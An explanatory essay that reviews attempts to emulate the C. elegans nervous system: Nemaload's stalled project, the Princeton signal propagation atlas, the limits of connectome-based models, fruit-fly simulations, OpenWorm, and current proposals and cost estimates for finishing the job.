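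How much a decade without an emulation should change anyone's mind depends on how hard people tried. Let $f$ be the chance that somebody makes a properly funded attempt during the decade. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that such an attempt would succeed with probability 0.8 if the problem is fairly easy and 0.1 if it is hard, and that nothing less than a proper attempt would succeed. The chance of ending the decade without an emulation is then

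$$P(\text{none}\mid\text{easy}) = 1 - 0.8f, \qquad P(\text{none}\mid\text{hard}) = 1 - 0.1f$$

If $f = 0.9$, these come to 0.28 and 0.91, and someone who started out 50% confident that the problem is hard should end up about 76% confident. If $f = 0.05$, they come to 0.96 and 0.995, and the same person should end up at 51%.

Nemaload had about $110,000 in funding, and only a few person-years of work followed it, so the real decade looks much more like the second case. Nemaload's slow start is a reason, though, to think the problem was harder than Dalrymple had expected, as he admitted. But it is little evidence of whether the problem was ten times harder or a thousand.

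A prediction of when an emulation will exist also has to account for the lack of funding. In the example with $f = 0.05$, even an easy emulation has only a 4% chance of existing by the end of the decade. So niconiconi was right to treat the lack of funding as a reason to expect a later date, whether or not it is also evidence of difficulty.

It is less clear that this applies to people as well as worms. If Dalrymple is right that worm emulation struggled partly because it held no promise for medicine, human brain research should attract money more easily, and at least once it did. Asterisk recounts that in 2013, around the time Nemaload was winding down, the neuroscientist Henry Markram secured about €1 billion from the European Union to simulate the human brain. That was roughly a thousand times Nemaload's full budget. Markram's project still missed its goals, which were vague and which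 many people had considered unrealistic from the start, so a lack of money was evidently not the only obstacle.

Some commenters thought the obstacles lay in the biology. One pointed to research showing that averaging measurements from different animals can produce a model neuron that does not work. Suppose a neuron needs the product of two of its electrical properties to be 4. The values might be 1 and 4 in one worm, and 4 and 1 in another. Both averages are 2.5, and their product is 6.25, so the averaged neuron fails even though both real ones work. Measuring more worms would only make the wrong average more precise. Nemaload would have risked this problem if it had pooled data from many worms. Fitting a separate model to each worm avoids the problem but requires far more data from each one.

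Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, used the worm as one of his eight examples. He was arguing against a route to human uploads in which researchers measure how every neuron turns inputs into outputs, connect the neurons as in the scan and run the result, without understanding what the brain is computing. Byrnes worried that when the simulation goes wrong, nobody will know what they failed to measure. He wrote that he was "pretty unfamiliar with the details" of the worm example and referred readers to niconiconi's post, which had itself been written largely to ask what had happened. When a commenter took the example to mean that human uploads were very far off, Byrnes replied that it was less conclusive than it seemed, since Dalrymple knew the worm work intimately and was still hopeful.

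Byrnes also cites a group of about thirty neurons that controls stomach movements in lobsters and other crustaceans. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades, have its wiring diagram and can record from its cells, but still cannot fully explain how it works. Byrnes took this example from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and warned that he had not checked it. Explaining a circuit is also not quite the same as copying one. Even so, the example is better evidence for his pessimism than a worm project that ran out of money, because it is harder to blame on a lack of effort.

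People also cite the worm as a warning about publicity. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains that Eon's brain model only selected actions such as walking or grooming, while ready-made controllers moved the body, so a short script could have produced much the same video. One commenter found it depressing how closely Eon's claim resembled those made about worms twelve years earlier.

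### Whether anyone should want it

Commenters in the 2021 thread disagreed about whether the lack of progress was bad. One was surprised that niconiconi treated emulation as desirable, and suggested that the delay might be "a quite good thing". Another strongly disagreed, arguing that an uploaded mind could keep backups and so escape many causes of death. They accepted that uploading might increase the danger from advanced AI, but thought it much more likely to help.

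Dalrymple did not think the benefits justified developing emulation soon, but he considered studying simple nervous systems weakly good for AI safety. It might help people understand how artificial networks make decisions, and he did not expect it to make AI more capable until researchers reached animals at about the level of a spider. He had little confidence that methods developed on worms would transfer to AI at all.

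Two years later, in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines @ WBE Workshop 2023*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed uploading humans by scanning preserved brains with a method that expands the tissue and labels its proteins with fluorescent tags. He called this the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. In the dialogue *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), the organiser said uploading was attractive because, if AI is advancing too fast for safety researchers to keep up, uploading them would let them think faster.

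Lisa Thiergart, who had also spoken at the workshop, cited the worm in that dialogue as one guide to how long such work takes. She noted that the work had taken longer than experts predicted, but with few people and little investment. Dalrymple's main concern was a technical one, the proteins in neurons' membranes. He put the chance that they would be an obstacle at about 70%, because a scan has to show how much of each kind is present as well as the shape of the cell. To find out whether a scan captures enough, he suggested practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. Researchers would record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a simulation built from the scan reproduced the recording. The organiser pointed out that an organoid doesn't do anything, whereas an uploaded worm could be tested on whether it remembered where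 to look for food.

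## What experiments since 2014 show about the plan

Nemaload ended with images of worms but apparently no reliable recordings of their neurons. In 2014 Robert Prevedel and colleagues recorded calcium signals across a whole worm with a light-field microscope, the type Nemaload had been writing software for. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, counts this as a proof of concept. Dalrymple's method was apparently workable, although the larger studies described below used a different kind of microscope.

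### Recording and naming the neurons

Crawling worms are harder to record than still ones. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), a worm's head is about 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow. But in 2023 Adam Atanas and colleagues published 16-minute recordings of about 60 crawling worms, each covering around 150 neurons in the head. Their microscope took only 1.7 three-dimensional images a second, so it would have missed fast changes in neural activity.

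A recording of 150 neurons covers about half the nervous system. But Schons, who also worked on the survey, says the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third. By either figure, nobody has recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, the survey's threshold for a "whole" recording.

Researchers also have to know which neuron each glowing spot is. Nemaload's programmers had started on this by tracing the worm's central axis. In 2021 Eviatar Yemini and colleagues introduced NeuroPAL, a strain of worm genetically engineered so that its neurons make fluorescent proteins in several colours. The pattern of colours is the same from worm to worm, so a neuron's colour and position together nearly always identify it. The colours do not show activity, so the worm needs a separate calcium-sensitive protein for that. Some neurons are still hard to identify because they glow too dimly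 or sit in a crowded cluster.

### The signal propagation atlas

In October 2021 Dalrymple wrote that he could not find any publication that combined imaging of the full nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. He still thought this combination was necessary for working out a functional model. Researchers had combined the two methods on a small scale by the time Nemaload wound down. *Simultaneous optogenetic manipulation and calcium imaging in freely moving C. elegans* (2013) describes an instrument that imaged one neuron in a crawling worm while activating others.

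Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton published the study Dalrymple was looking for, *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues), in 2023. Leifer's earlier laser system at Harvard had been the best evidence for the plan in 2011. For the new study, his group engineered worms whose neurons all carried a calcium indicator, the NeuroPAL colours and a protein that purple light activates. They used a two-photon laser, as Dalrymple had proposed, to confine the stimulation to a spot the size of one neuron.

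The team recorded 113 awake, immobilised worms for up to 40 minutes each. Every 30 seconds they activated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. They measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, between 1 and 59 times each. This is two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, but only about a quarter of the 90,902 in the whole worm.

Leifer's group could have made up to about 9,000 stimulations, three times the number needed to cover the whole worm if a microscope could image every neuron. They still fell well short of full coverage because they imaged only the head and could not identify every neuron in every worm.

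Randi and colleagues tested whether a neuron had responded by comparing its activity with recordings made without stimulation. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed. The other 94% may include connected pairs, because the test was strict and a separate test for the absence of a connection left many pairs undecided.

For each response, the team then fitted a kernel, a function that converts the activity $a$ of the stimulated neuron into the activity $b$ of the responding one:

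$$b(t) = \int_0^\infty k(\tau)\,a(t-\tau)\,d\tau$$

The value $k(\tau)$ gives the effect of activity in $a$ on $b$ $\tau$ seconds later. A positive kernel means excitation and a negative one means inhibition, and the kernel's shape shows how fast the signal travels. The kernels therefore supply the signs, strengths and timings missing from the connectome. For most pairs, however, the response varied between trials and animals, and sometimes changed sign.

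A kernel also includes every route between the two neurons. In the three-neuron circuit used earlier to explain the perturbations, stimulating C raises B by $w + v$, the indirect and direct effects together. In a larger network with linear connections, let $W$ hold the direct weights, $u$ the stimulation and $x$ the activity once the network has settled. Then

$$x = Wx + u \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = (I - W)^{-1}u$$

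where $I$ is the identity matrix. Stimulating one neuron reveals one column of $(I-W)^{-1}$. With every column, a researcher could invert the matrix and recover $W$. But a third of the head's pairs are missing from the atlas, and Randi and colleagues think that the inversion might need cleaner measurements than theirs. Without $W$, the atlas can predict how the network responds to an input, if the effects simply add up. It can't predict what happens when a neuron dies or when learning changes a single connection.

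### Where the wiring diagram fails

Leifer's group also tested how well the connectome predicted their results. They built a model of the worm's network, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection, gene expression to set whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the model's neurons one at a time. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to respond more in real worms. Across all pairs, however, $R^2$ was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair.

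They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. If the connectome were a circuit diagram that lacked only its symbols, as Dalrymple had put it, fitting the strengths and signs should have fixed most of the problem. This suggests that the diagram is also missing some connections. The test isn't decisive, because the fitting treated the network as linear and the model's other assumptions could also be wrong.

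Experiments on a neuron called RID provide evidence that is independent of the model. RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it does not contact directly. The shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps and depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. The responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that cannot properly release dense-core vesicles, the packets in which neurons store peptides. The most likely explanation is that RID releases peptides that drift to the other cells.

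Randi and colleagues looked for other cases by recording 18 of the mutants. They found 53 pairs of neurons with a clear connection in ordinary worms and clear evidence of no connection in the mutants. They consider this a lower bound, since many pairs probably communicate both through synapses and outside them. Signals within the 53 pairs travelled about as fast as those within other pairs, so at least some peptides do more than slowly adjust the worm's general state.

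These signals would be hard to add to a model built from anatomy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and that researchers have matched 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Hormones, which had already stumped the Nemaload team, pose a similar problem. Stimulation partly avoids this problem, because a kernel includes a signal's effect even if nobody knows how the signal travelled. On this point, the atlas supports Dalrymple's method more strongly than his own argument did.

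### Predicting what the worm does when left alone

Leifer's group next tested whether the atlas could predict spontaneous activity. They recorded immobilised worms that lacked the light-sensitive protein and measured how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rose and fell together. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, the model based on the connectome did somewhat better, and the atlas's kernels did best.

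The kernels performed much better when only six neurons drove the simulated network. Randi, Sharma and colleagues chose those neurons by how well they matched the recorded activity (*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, 2022 preprint), so some of this improvement comes from that selection. But the kernels also beat the connectome when every neuron drove the network. This is still a fairly modest test, because a simulation can reproduce the correlations without predicting what any neuron will do next.

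The worms were also not quite normal. After taking the drug that switches on the light-sensitive protein, but before the researchers immobilised them, worms of this strain crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The team also stimulated one neuron at a time, in a mostly random order, and pooled the results from all the animals. Dalrymple had wanted to use a statistical model to choose each stimulation, and ultimately to copy a particular worm.

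The atlas also helps settle whether more money would have saved Nemaload. It relied on NeuroPAL, from 2021, and a calcium indicator from the GCaMP6 family, which Asterisk dates to between 2013 and 2015. Dalrymple could not have bought either in 2012. With the full $1 million he might have developed substitutes, but that would have added to an already long list of required breakthroughs.

### What the fruit-fly models add

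Work on fruit flies suggests that a connectome can be more useful. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from the wiring of all 140,000 or so neurons in a fly's brain. The model calculates each neuron's firing rate from its inputs, the strengths of its connections and whether they excite or inhibit. When the researchers simulated a sugar signal in the taste neurons, the neurons that extend the proboscis fired, as they would in a real fly. Schons says the simulated activity matches recordings to a reasonable degree, and Asterisk reports that other researchers have used the model to predict activity involved in taste, grooming and locomotion.

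Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. They took the connections from a connectome and found the missing parameters by training the network to detect motion. Their model also predicts many of the responses experimenters have measured.

If Dalrymple meant that a wiring diagram is nearly useless, the fly models are good evidence against him. But Shiu's model also needs the signs of the connections and assumptions about how neurons behave, and Lappalainen's also needs a guess about what the circuit is for. The models don't refute the more cautious claim that the wiring is not enough for an emulation. Most of Shiu's virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, and the model does not fly, socialise or learn.

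It is a little surprising that a similar method did so badly in the worm. One reason may be that Shiu's group looked at circuits with a known function, whereas Leifer's tried to predict the response of every pair of neurons it had measured. The worm may also be unusually hard to predict from its wiring diagram. Randi and colleagues point out that peptides have to diffuse to their targets, which may work better in a very small animal than in one with a large brain.

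### Worm models in 2026

OpenWorm is still active, and its February 2026 design document sets a target for the default model. The simulated worm should come within 15% of real worms on five measures of movement, including its speed and how often it bends. The document marks four of the scripts for checking this as possibly still "to be created". A second target, that correlations between the simulated neurons should resemble those in recordings, is probably more informative, since a model can move like a worm even if its neural activity is wrong.

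The project had already produced waves of muscle activity that travel from head to tail, the pattern a worm needs to crawl forwards. But the modellers supplied the rhythm by sending regular pulses of current into two motor neurons and stimulating the head muscles directly, so the simulated circuit only passed the wave along.

Some of the measurements Larson hoped for in 2011 now exist, and OpenWorm maintains a software package that includes the Princeton atlas. But the default model still gives every chemical synapse the same strength.

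Other groups have built many worm models. One of the more detailed is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It connects 136 neurons, with 14 classes of ion channel, to a simulated body and surroundings, so the worm's movements change what it senses. The virtual worm follows a chemical trail in a realistic zigzag. But an optimisation program set its synaptic weights, so the worry about the Hiroshima worm also applies to BAAIWorm.

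In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks, with no biophysics, on recordings from 284 worms, using the first half of each recording to predict the second. The best network could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds, but it had no body and produced no behaviour. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulation with the atlas more directly, by mapping how a simulated circuit for forward and backward movement responds when each of its neurons is stimulated.

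This work has not produced an emulation of the worm. Schons wrote in 2026 that critics commonly cite the lack of a working emulation, and he did not dispute that none existed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe learning as a future goal for OpenWorm.

### Proposals to finish the job

In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker et al., 2023), 37 researchers, including Boyden and Yemini, proposed something close to Nemaload on an industrial scale. They suggested measuring how each neuron's output depends on its inputs, then combining the results in a simulation that includes a body. They thought OpenWorm had lacked the right data.

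In their design, each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of making the light-sensitive protein, so about two of a worm's 302 neurons would respond to light. A flash over the whole animal would activate only those, so the design does not require a laser that can target single cells. The responsive neurons would differ from worm to worm. Machines would line up ten paralysed worms at a time under the microscope, and one set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year.

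Haspel and colleagues estimated that they would need about 900,000 seconds of recordings, for example 1,000 seconds from each of 900 worms. (They give this as 250 days, but it is 250 hours.) They stress that the estimate is very uncertain, and it partly depends on simple models that real neurons may not resemble. In one such model, with 100 neurons, longer recordings improved the predictions somewhat, while artificial perturbations improved them dramatically. This fits Dalrymple's argument, though the argument would hold more easily in a simple linear network than in a real nervous system.

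The 2025 essay in Asterisk proposes recording thousands of worms with faster microscopes and using machine learning to find equations that fit the data. The equations would give the strength of every connection and the electrical properties of every neuron. However, if the recordings came only from undisturbed worms, the method would have the same problem that Dalrymple wanted to solve with perturbations.

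Boyden and Körding want to add molecular data. They point out that the existing data on the worm's wiring, gene expression and activity are hard to combine because they come from different animals. They would stimulate and record a worm's neurons, then preserve the worm and map its connections and proteins with expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show fine detail. With data from enough worms, researchers might learn to predict what a neuron does from its molecules. Boyden and Körding would test the resulting model by, for example, removing an ion channel from both it and a real worm and comparing the two. Staining the worm may be difficult because, as Zanichelli and colleagues warn, its tough outer layer often keeps the chemicals out.

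Current cost estimates are far higher than Dalrymple's $1 million. Schons estimates that a well-validated emulation of a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, would take three to eight years and probably cost about $100 million. The estimate is partly guesswork, and a worm alone might be cheaper. But the first worm connectome cost roughly $5 million in 2025 dollars, or about $16,500 per neuron, and measuring what the neurons do is much harder, so $1 million looks low.

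These projects might also succeed without producing the upload that Dalrymple wanted. Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their minimum goals because learning takes longer than the few minutes they can record. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to combine data from many animals. Boyden and Körding's proposal probably comes closest to an upload, because measuring the activity, wiring and molecules of the same worm might let researchers see what training had changed in it.
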